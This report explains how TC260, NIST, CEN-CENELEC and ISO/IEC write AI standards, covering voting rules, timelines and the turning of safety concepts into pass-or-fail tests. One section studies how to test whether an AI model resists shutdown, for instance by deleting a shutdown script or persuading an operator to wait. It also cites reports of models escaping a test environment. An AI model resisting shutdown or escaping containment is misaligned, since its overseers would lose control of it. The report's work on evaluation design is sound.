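# Technical standards committees and frontier AI safety: how TC260, NIST, CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC write testable norms, who shapes them, and whether rival states can agree through them

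## What technical standards are and which bodies write them for AI

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body has approved and that sets rules, guidelines or test methods for repeated use. Standards specify, for example, the corner fittings of shipping containers and how laboratories measure lead in paint. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are fairly new. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint AI committee in 2017. A European committee followed in 2021, and China's cybersecurity standards committee created a dedicated AI working group in 2026. Much of their work concerns AI in general, and a smaller part concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

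Two dangers dominate discussion of frontier AI safety. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by getting its help to make a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Several large developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their models.

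Official definitions of a standard differ on whether it requires consensus and whether it must be voluntary. The usual wording, which the Croatian standards institute HZN reproduces, requires consensus, meaning that participants must broadly agree before the document is published. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also covers documents without consensus, but it reserves the word "standard" for voluntary ones. It calls a mandatory document that lays down product characteristics a "technical regulation". China uses "standard" for both kinds, labelling its national standards GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are only recommended. A mandatory GB standard is therefore a technical regulation under the WTO agreement.

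Unlike a law, a voluntary standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a court gives it weight. A company writes its own policies, including frontier safety frameworks, and can change them at will. Research benchmarks are easier to confuse with standards, because both can contain tests. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers publish so that others can compare models. It usually has no pass mark. To turn a benchmark into a standard, a committee has to settle matters that researchers often leave open, such as who runs the test and what score is good enough.

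### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards fix what words mean. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers AI concepts and terms. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, records that its AI subcommittee backed a request in 2023 to make the document free. Definitions determine what a rule covers. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) points out in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that two countries can create unnecessary trade barriers by regulating the same risk in different words. Definitions also date quickly in AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system after five years.

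A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product performs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an example for AI. An auditor applying it checks, for example, who in the company is responsible for AI risks and whether the company reviews those risks. A developer could pass this audit and still release a model that does badly on a safety evaluation.

A test method standard specifies how a laboratory should measure something, but need not state which result is acceptable. China's GB/T 45288.2-2025 sets out metrics and methods for evaluating large AI models. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) considers the series to be the country's first national evaluation framework for such models, according to *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) from SESEC, an EU-backed project that follows standards work in China.

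One example of a product requirement is a planned mandatory Chinese standard for "intelligent agent applications", software that can call on other tools to carry out a user's task. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), its provisions include human intervention in high-risk operations, logging and emergency shutdown. Participants objected that "intelligent agent" had not been clearly defined. This matters more in a mandatory standard than in a voluntary guide, because companies would not know whether they had to comply.

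### How a voluntary document gains force

The most direct way for a standard to gain legal effect is citation in law, and the European Union has the most developed version of this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards organisations to write a standard that covers particular legal requirements. If the Commission finds the result adequate, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets the requirements. China ties standards to rules more loosely. The three-part GB/T 45288 series is voluntary, but SESEC notes that it was written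 to support binding measures on generative AI services.

Through procurement, a buyer can require a standard without new legislation by writing it into a contract, and a supplier that won't follow it loses the sale. Governments are large enough buyers for this to change a market. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists a proposed specification for the security of large models in government use, the sort of document a ministry could attach to a tender.

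Conformity assessment is a check that a product or organisation meets a standard, done by the maker or an outside body. When an outside body issues a certificate, customers can demand it without reading the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 permits outside certification, as da Fonseca Azevedo explains. But a certificate is about as reliable as the auditor behind it. In 2022 the international AI committee opened a ballot on a further standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

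Courts give standards weight less predictably. In negligence cases, courts often have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. Ignoring the standard looks bad, and following it helps but doesn't guarantee a win. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them. An AI developer that did only what its competitors did could also be held liable.

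Trade law specifically favours international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement requires governments to base technical regulations on the relevant international standard, where one exists or is nearly finished. If a regulation accords with the standard and pursues a legitimate aim such as safety or national security, Article 2.5 requires other members to presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they may try to rebut this. A code of good practice annexed to the agreement places a parallel duty on standards bodies and gives interested parties at least 60 days to comment on a draft. The agreement counts a body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. Governments therefore have good reason to care who drafts a text from ISO and IEC, since it can become the starting point for regulation in countries whose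 experts had little to do with it.

It is much less certain how far this applies to frontier AI. A government may set an international standard aside if it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate aim. The agreement also covers goods but not services, and a model that customers use over the internet looks much more like a service than a model built into a car or robot does. Da Fonseca Azevedo treats it as an open question whether AI falls under the agreement, although governments already notify AI measures to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement. The European Commission says European standards work relies on international standards where possible, but it judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and it asked for a new standard.

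### The four main bodies

Four bodies do most of the work relevant to this report. TC260 is a Chinese national committee, and NIST is a US government agency. The other two, CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC, work through European and international committees that belong to no single country.

| Body | Set up | What it is | Who takes part | Force of its documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | 2002 | Chinese national technical committee on cybersecurity | Organisations registered in China, including foreign-owned firms | GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards recommended |
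| NIST | 1901 | US government agency without regulatory powers | Its own staff, with outside comment and collaboration | Voluntary unless a law, contract or agency order adopts them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | 2021 | Joint AI committee of two European standards organisations | Experts who join through national standards bodies | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once cited in the Official Journal |
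| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 2017 | International AI subcommittee | National standards bodies, plus liaison organisations without a vote | Voluntary, but favoured by WTO rules as a basis for regulation |

TC260 is China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. UNIDIR's database entry under the committee's older name, *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, gives its founding date as 15 April 2002. It is separate from ISO's TC 260, which deals with human resource management. Committees of this type have no legal personality. The Standardization Administration of China approves them, and a national one needs at least 25 members, drawn from producers, users, consumers and public bodies among others, according to the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's guide for applicants, *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*. TC260 still has close ties to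 the state, as its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

Organisations draft standards through TC260's working groups. SESEC reported that WG9, the working group for AI, had 89 member organisations in April 2026, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. The call for members was open to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies with legal personality and registration in China (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so a foreign laboratory can join only through a Chinese entity.

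The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators of TC260's work have to choose between them. English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for harm that a system causes and "security" for protection against attackers. SESEC's report on the April meeting used "AI Safety" in its headline, while the web version, SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), used "AI Security" in the same headline. A Chinese "AI security" standard may therefore deal with stolen data, harmful content or loss of control, and readers have to check the text to find out which.

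The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Congress founded it in 1901 because American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany. Unlike a standards committee, it has no members and doesn't ballot countries or companies. It does research, publishes guidance such as its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and sends experts to committees elsewhere. A 1995 law made it responsible for coordinating the government's standards work with the private sector's, but it doesn't control how other federal agencies do their standards work, according to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and supports the development of AI standards.

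Private organisations run American standards committees. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the groups that write American standards and represents the country in ISO. One of those groups is INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, whose AI committee prepares the US position for the international AI committee. A national committee with that task is called a mirror committee. China's mirror committee is SAC/TC28/SC42, with CESI as its secretariat. This committee, not TC260, produced the GB/T 45288 test methods.

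JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, CEN, which covers general subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones. Both are associations of national standards bodies rather than EU agencies, and their members include bodies from non-EU countries such as Norway and the United Kingdom. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat. CEN-CENELEC tasks the committee with adopting suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and writing European ones where the market or EU law needs something else. Experts apply to join through a national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings to check for gaps between the drafts and the AI Act, but they do not write the drafts.

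SC 42 is the international counterpart, a subcommittee of the ISO and IEC joint committee on information technology. The joint committee resolved to create it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so a company or university takes part through its national delegation. Outside organisations can have liaison status, which lets them see documents and join discussions but not vote. ISO lists the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, among them. ANSI holds the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, is chairman until the end of 2027. China also takes part on a large scale. In December 2025 SESEC counted more than 100 experts from the Chinese mirror committee registered with SC 42, with Chinese conveners leading its working groups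 on data and on computational methods.

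## How a draft becomes an approved standard

SC 42 follows the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees. This year's edition merged several sets of rules, including a supplement for the joint information technology committee, into a single procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). CEN-CENELEC, China and the United States each have their own procedures. They are easiest to compare by following one hypothetical proposal, a standard for testing whether an AI model gives useful help to a person trying to make a biological weapon.

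### ISO and IEC

National standards bodies, the committee's secretariat and some liaison organisations can all propose the work. The countries that have committed to participate actively, called P-members, vote on whether to accept it. If they accept it, the text goes through up to four drafts.

| Stage | What happens | Length | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work item proposal | P-members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) |
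| Working draft | A project leader and national experts write the text | Open | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | Members send comments, often over several rounds | 8 to 16 weeks a round | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
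| Final draft | All national bodies vote again | 6 weeks | The same two conditions |

Each country has one vote. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without a justification at the proposal stage or technical comments at later stages. National bodies that are not P-members can also vote on the enquiry and final drafts, and their negative votes count towards the one-quarter limit.

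Suppose 36 P-members return a ballot on the enquiry draft of the biological weapons test, with 24 voting yes, 9 voting no and 3 abstaining. Abstentions don't count, so 24 of 33 votes, or 72.7%, are in favour, which is above the required two-thirds. Nine other national bodies also vote, six in favour and three against. Across all 42 votes, 12 are against, or 28.6%, and the draft fails because this is more than a quarter. But if two of the P-members that voted no sent no technical comments, their votes don't count either. Then 10 of 40 votes are against, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes.

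After a failed ballot, the committee can put a revised text to an eight-week vote, return to the committee draft, aim for a lesser kind of document or drop the project. If a draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes to publication without the final vote. Once voting on a final draft begins, nobody can make technical changes to it, and any comments are held for the next review.

At their default lengths, the three ballots and one round of committee comments take 38 weeks, not counting any time spent writing. Central staff automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached its final ballot within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results from a test method doesn't count towards the limit. This exemption would help with the biological weapons test, because different laboratories would have to show that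 they get similar results from the same model.

### CEN-CENELEC

In Europe, at least five members must commit to the work. The national bodies then accept a "standstill", agreeing not to publish national standards that could undermine the European one. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the draft goes to a 12-week enquiry, in which the public can comment and the members vote. The technical committee deals with the comments and sends a final text to an eight-week formal vote.

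Large countries have more weight in CEN and CENELEC votes than in ISO. Under CEN's procedure, a document needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of votes weighted by a fixed table. A joint committee such as JTC 21 uses the procedure of whichever organisation leads on each document.

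If the Commission requested the standard, as it did for the AI Act, the votes are counted twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). A draft that passes the EEA count is adopted even if it fails the full count. If it passes only the full count, it goes to the Technical Board, and if the board can't reach consensus, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. CEN and CENELEC adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*. Türkiye has the largest population of any member, but because it is outside the EEA, it can neither block a standard for the AI Act nor push one through.

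Germany and France together have 33.3% of the population in the EEA count under CEN's population rule. If they vote against a draft and everyone else votes in favour, the draft gets 66.7% and passes. If Belgium also votes against it, the draft gets 64.1% and falls short of the threshold.

EEA members must adopt an approved European standard as an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO and IEC members can choose whether to adopt an international standard. As in ISO, a European committee can skip the final vote and publish a standard directly if the enquiry result is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their late AI standards, including wider use of direct publication.

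### China

In China, state agencies make the final decision. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (Administrative Measures for National Standards, 2022) lists the stages from proposal and project approval through drafting, comment and technical review to notification abroad, numbering and publication. For the biological weapons test to become a recommended standard, the Standardization Administration would have to approve the project at the start and the finished text at the end. TC260 would organise the work in between. Its participation rules (translated by SESEC, 2019) make a lead organisation responsible for drafting and revising the text, and set requirements for other participants.

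A mandatory standard requires more government involvement. Under the regulator's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (Measures on Mandatory National Standards, 2020), the responsible ministry proposes the standard and organises the drafting, comments and technical review. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the standard or authorises another body to do so. The standard must protect health, property, national security or the environment, or meet a basic need of economic and social management. Existing law or regulations must also allow a government department to supervise compliance and act against violators. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons would easily qualify on national security grounds, but a regulator would still need the power to punish developers that failed to run it.

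In December 2024 the authorities tightened the timetable. SESEC reports that a mandatory standard should now generally take no more than 24 months, with an extension of up to 12 months, and a recommended one no more than 18, with an extension of up to 6. Even with the extension, a recommended standard has less time than an ordinary ISO project.

TC260 can work faster still by issuing practice guidelines and technical documents in its own name. These are not national standards and don't need the Standardization Administration's approval. TC260 released a draft of its technical document on security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023 and the final text in February 2024.

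The national data standards committee, which is separate from TC260, sets out its procedure for technical documents in *全国数据标准化技术委员会技术文件制修订工作程序（试行）* (2025). The public has about 30 days to comment on a draft. The secretariat then brings together experts, who review the text and try to agree on it. If they can't, they vote, and the text passes if at least two-thirds of those voting are in favour and no more than a quarter are against. These thresholds are almost the same as ISO's, but the voters are invited experts rather than countries. Projects end automatically if they overrun their deadline, generally a year. The committee may later recommend a mature document as a national standard.

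### The United States

An American version of the test could come from INCITS, which works under ANSI's rules, or from NIST.

ANSI (2025) requires the committees it accredits to admit anyone with a direct and material interest and to seek a balance of interests. For safety-related standards, balance has traditionally meant that no single interest category, such as producers or users, holds more than a third of the seats. Each committee sets its own voting threshold. In ANSI's example, a majority of members must vote (abstentions count), and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. The committee must try to resolve every objection and tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. It must also show unresolved objections to its voting members, who can then change their votes.

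An objector who thinks the committee broke these rules can appeal, first to the committee's parent organisation and then to ANSI. In January 2024, for example, the forensic document examiner Andrew Sulner and six other commenters complained in writing that one interest group dominated the process for setting examiners' training requirements. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences, which sponsored the standard, could produce no record of having investigated the complaint. In August 2026 ANSI (2026) reversed its approval of the standard for that reason alone. The appeal panel did not decide whether anyone had dominated the committee, though it noted that this can happen even when the numbers are balanced. It also refused Sulner's request to restore an option for part-time training, because it has no authority over technical content. An objector to an American National Standard on frontier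 AI could use the same route to get a fair hearing, but not to change the standard's tests.

NIST ordinarily publishes a draft, invites comments, revises the text and issues it when its staff consider it ready. Companies have no vote in this process and cannot appeal the result to an ANSI panel. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework went through two full drafts and took about 18 months, from a first request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it offers to standards committees as a starting point. Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), its information technology laboratory can also run a formal process, canvassing interested parties for evidence of consensus under ANSI's rules.

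### What consensus means

A standards body can reach consensus even if some participants disagree. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus, which ISO and IEC define in the same words, is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

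This definition leaves a lot to the judgment of the committee's leadership. In ISO and IEC, the leadership decides case by case which interests are concerned and whether an objector represents an important part of them. If the objector does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it doesn't have to succeed, and ISO/IEC adds that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair doubts whether there is consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of P-members can be enough. European committees can fall back on a majority vote if they record the opposition. A few companies in two countries build most of the leading AI models, so one chair could reasonably treat either country's industry as an important part of the interests concerned, while another might not.

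A minority can still slow a text down. When an ISO or IEC secretariat proposes to move a committee draft forward, any two P-members can force a meeting about it instead. If the meeting doesn't produce agreement, another draft follows within 12 weeks. A national body can also appeal against a decision within eight weeks, through up to three levels, although work on the draft continues in the meantime. Delay can end a project, because staff normally cancel one that hasn't reached the enquiry stage by month 30. Opponents who can't gather a quarter of the votes might still stop a project by delaying the committee until then.

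Perhaps more often, a minority changes the text. A country cannot make a yes vote conditional on the committee accepting its amendments. It has to vote no and send technical comments, and the committee must respond to every comment and make every attempt to resolve negative votes. If the ballot was close, the committee has a strong reason to make concessions. In the biological weapons example, the easiest concession would probably be to remove the pass mark, the score that a model must achieve. The standard would keep its test method but lose the part that most constrained developers, and several opponents might then drop their objections.

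### The speed problem

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Companies kept releasing new flagship models every few months in 2026. An ISO project started in May 2025 would have until May 2028 to reach its final ballot, without an extension. A recommended Chinese standard started that same month would have had until November 2026.

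The end of the process is also slow. After a committee submits its final text, the central office has up to 12 weeks to send it out for a six-week vote, and publication can take another six weeks. Together, these steps can take nearly half a year, during which the technical content cannot change. Anthropic took about as long to go from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5.

Counting model releases exaggerates the problem somewhat, because much of a standard doesn't depend on any particular model. A requirement to test for biological misuse before release would make as much sense in 2028 as in 2025. But the test itself goes out of date, unlike a laboratory method for measuring lead in paint, which can last for decades because lead doesn't change. Newer models may answer every question in the test, and people may find ways of getting help from a model that the test doesn't cover.

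### Faster documents and what they give up

One remedy is to publish something less than a full standard. ISO and IEC committees can issue a technical specification, which may contain requirements, after a single eight-week ballot. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve it, with no enquiry stage and no separate limit on votes against. But ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, so rival camps could each publish their own test. In Europe, a technical specification needs the same weighted majority as a full standard, but takes only one 12-week vote. Members may keep national standards that conflict with it. It also can't become a harmonised standard, so it gives no presumption of conformity, and developers would lack the main legal reason to follow it.

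For urgent needs, ISO and IEC have an even lighter document, the publicly available specification. A simple majority of P-members voting can approve one, and the chair can start a ballot to adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. This might suit a test developed by an industry group. However, it could pass with nearly half of the voting countries opposed, and it lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. CEN and CENELEC have workshop agreements, which reflect consensus only among the people and organisations that took part. These agreements cannot cover safety matters, which would probably rule out a biological weapons test.

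Committees can also revise standards more often. ISO and IEC must review a first edition within five years, but a committee can set an earlier date or start a revision at any time. An amendment opens only part of the text to comment, so the committee does not have to reargue the rest. It still has to go through the usual drafts and ballots, and after two amendments the committee must produce a new edition. American committees can put a standard under continuous maintenance, which keeps it open for comment at all times. But frequent revision can force a company that has just paid for an audit to get another one, and it leaves a law that cites a particular edition out of date until somebody updates it.

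The most promising approach for frontier AI is probably to split the standard in two. The main text would set out who runs the tests, when, how independent the testers must be and what happens after a bad result. This part could stay the same for years. The tests would go in an annex that the committee could replace. ISO and IEC already allow a maintenance agency for documents that need frequent changes, which might suit this annex. Their technical management boards appoint the agency's members and must specifically authorise it to issue amendments. Without that authority, each new annex would go back through the ballots, and the arrangement would save much less time.

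With that authority, a small group would decide what counts as a dangerous result, and countries that had disagreed about the pass mark would contest who sat on the agency. Certificates would also become harder to interpret, because two developers could hold one for the same standard after passing quite different tests. A buyer or regulator would need to check which version of the annex applied.

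## How a safety concept becomes a test that can be passed or failed

To fill such an annex, a committee has to turn a worry about AI into a pass-or-fail test. It has to name the hazard, define the property that a safe model would have, choose what to measure, specify the procedure, set a pass mark and say who checks the result. Committee members could reasonably disagree at each of these steps, even for a requirement as simple-sounding as "The model does not resist shutdown".

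### Testing whether a model resists shutdown

The hazard in this case is loss of control, specifically an AI agent that keeps working after its operator has tried to stop it. Members may still have different events in mind. Some will worry about a model that evades a stop command unprompted, and others about a criminal who orders a stolen model to keep itself running. To test for the first, a laboratory has to give the model an ordinary task and watch what it does. To test for the second, it has to tell the model to evade shutdown and see whether it succeeds. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

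Then the committee has to define "resist". Deleting the shutdown script clearly counts, but asking the operator to reconsider or finishing a task before stopping might not. A bank would probably prefer an agent that completes a half-finished transfer to one that stops with the money missing from both accounts. The committee could avoid arguing about motives by defining resistance as any action that makes a stop command less likely to take effect within 60 seconds. But this definition would also cover a model that accidentally deletes the script while clearing disk space. Some members would say that such a model isn't resisting, and others that the operator has lost control either way.

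A laboratory also needs something to count. It might put the model in a simulated company network, give it a long task, send a stop command halfway through and count the runs in which the model interferes. Asking the model in a questionnaire whether it would accept shutdown would take far less work, but its answers might not match its behaviour. Even in the simulation, software can easily detect that the model has changed a file, but not that it has talked an operator into waiting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU jointly produced, warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score.

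The procedure probably takes the most work, because small choices can change the result. The committee has to decide whether the prompt tells the model to accept shutdown, how long the model may reason, how many times the laboratory repeats each scenario, and how hard testers should look for wording that provokes resistance. A developer might object that a sufficiently strange story can provoke almost any model, and testers could reply that millions of users will also produce strange situations. Tools matter too, since an agent with administrator rights has more ways to interfere than a chatbot, but realistic tools make the test itself riskier. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

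Suppose the laboratory runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the model interferes in 10 of the 1,000 runs, a failure rate of 1%. If all 10 failures came from the same scenario, the model failed that scenario 20% of the time. It would pass a rule that the average must stay below 2%, but fail a rule that no scenario may exceed 5%. Measurement alone can't settle which rule is right, because a 1% failure rate may be tolerable in an agent that books meeting rooms but not in one that runs a power station.

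Finally, someone has to run the test or check the results. The developer knows the model best and can test it before release, but it wants the model to pass. An outside laboratory has less reason to favor a pass, unless the developer pays it and could hire another laboratory instead. The laboratory needs access to unreleased models and some assurance that customers will get the version it tested. If it publishes its test scenarios, others can check its work, but developers can train their models on those scenarios.

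### A Chinese test with pass marks

China has already taken a different concept through all of these steps. GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (SAC/TC260, 2024), a technical document that TC260 issued in its own name, and took effect on 1 November 2025.

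The hazards are 31 listed risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and, for services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content. An output is acceptable if it contains none of these. The "qualified rate" is the share of sampled outputs that are acceptable, and the pass mark is 90%.

The assessment, described in an appendix, uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software such as keyword filters and classification models grades the answers to another random sample of at least 1,000. The service must reach 90% on both. A separate check uses at least 300 questions that the service should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second,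 so it can't pass by refusing everything. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", where a cautious developer might otherwise block all discussion.

The 90% mark is in the main text, but the sample sizes and refusal marks are in an appendix that the standard labels "for reference". The standard applies to service providers, and regulators and outside evaluators can also use it as a reference. It sets the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions, so two assessors could test the same service with quite different questions.

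Chance affects some of the results. A service whose true qualified rate is 88% will give an average of 880 acceptable answers in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. It needs 900 to pass, which is nearly two standard deviations above that average. The table gives the odds, assuming that every answer is independent and that the human and software graders judge equally well.

| True qualified rate | Chance of passing one sample of 1,000 | Chance of passing both samples |
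|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | About half | A little over a quarter |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

On these assumptions, the test separates a service at 88% from one at 92% very well. The refusal check is less precise because it uses fewer questions. With 300 questions, a service whose true refusal rate is 93% on questions it should refuse, two points below the 95% pass mark, has about a 10% chance of passing.

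In practice, answers are often not independent. Suppose the question bank consists of groups of ten near-copies, and a service gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. A thousand questions then provide only as much information as a hundred, and a service at 88% passes a single sample about a third of the time. Repeated attempts also help weak services. Even if answers were independent, a service at 88% that took the single-sample test 20 times, with fresh questions each time, would have a better than 40% chance of passing at least once. Evaluators can guard against this by preregistering the test, which means writing down and approving the plan before they start. The International Network considers this best practice.

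A service can also pass on average while failing every question on one subject. If the bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A service that answered all 25 unacceptably and everything else perfectly would score 97.5%. It would probably also pass the refusal check. If that bank has 500 questions, including the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and failing all 12 would leave the refusal rate at 96%.

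The 31 risks don't include loss of control or help with making weapons, although TC260's separate risk frameworks do. Some weapons instructions might count as "endangering national security", but a 90% pass mark would make little sense for them, because one working recipe in 1,000 answers could do more harm than a hundred rude answers.

### How much a clean record proves

For a rare and severe harm, a committee would probably want no failures, and would then have to decide how many runs without a failure are enough. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, a laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A single failure in the 1,000 runs would raise that limit to about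 0.47%.

A rate of 0.3% is still high for a model in wide use. If operators sent a million stop commands in a year, a model at that rate would resist 3,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million clean runs. At a minute per run, this would take 100 machines three weeks of continuous running, and the laboratory would have to repeat the runs for the next model.

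The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used. For frontier AI, getting a fair sample is harder than completing enough runs.

### Why frontier models are hard to measure

Much of the official guidance on measurement comes from NIST's voluntary AI 800 series. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists AI 800-1, draft advice to developers on managing the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026, covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run automated benchmark evaluations, and analyse and report the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. AI 800-3 followed in February and deals with statistics.

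AI 800-3 mainly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. NIST's *New Report* describes a comparison of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy must also allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. The same distinction applies to GB/T 45654. Suppose a question bank has exactly 2,000 questions and a service always answers each one the same way. A sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, so a service that scores 88% on the whole bank has only about a 0.4% chance of passing on one sample. Sampling that much of the bank gives a more precise estimate of the service's accuracy on the bank, but no more information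 about how it will handle the questions users ask.

NIST's statistical method also separates a model's variation between questions from its inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, but answered each question more consistently in one task than in the other. This matters for safety because developers can more easily fix a failure that recurs in the same place. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on 14 models tested in over 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Their accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but their reliability improved only marginally. The comment also objects that an average counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures, and it urges NIST to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and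 how severe the failures were. NIST's draft already noted that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behaviour.

Better statistics won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity. A model that answers difficult chemistry questions might not be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, since the novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale made with NIST's AI centre to help government agencies judge models' chemistry risks. A committee would need evidence that such a score tracks real danger before using it in a standard.

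An uplift study tests the danger more directly. Researchers compare how well people do a task with a model's help and with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. On 24 November 2026 NIST issued its first draft on this method, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses in some documents.) An uplift study needs human participants, so it is slower and more expensive than a benchmark. Researchers also can't ethically let people finish a biological weapon, so they have to study harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work.

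Testers may also fail to find an ability that the model has. Drawing out an ability, which evaluators call elicitation, can involve rewording prompts, giving the model longer to reason or switching off its safeguards. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer has an incentive to do too little because it wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers can also overdo elicitation by tuning their prompts on the same questions they later use to report results. The International Network therefore recommends separate sets of questions. Evaluators explore with a handful, tune on about 70 to 80% and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30%, which they don't look at beforehand.

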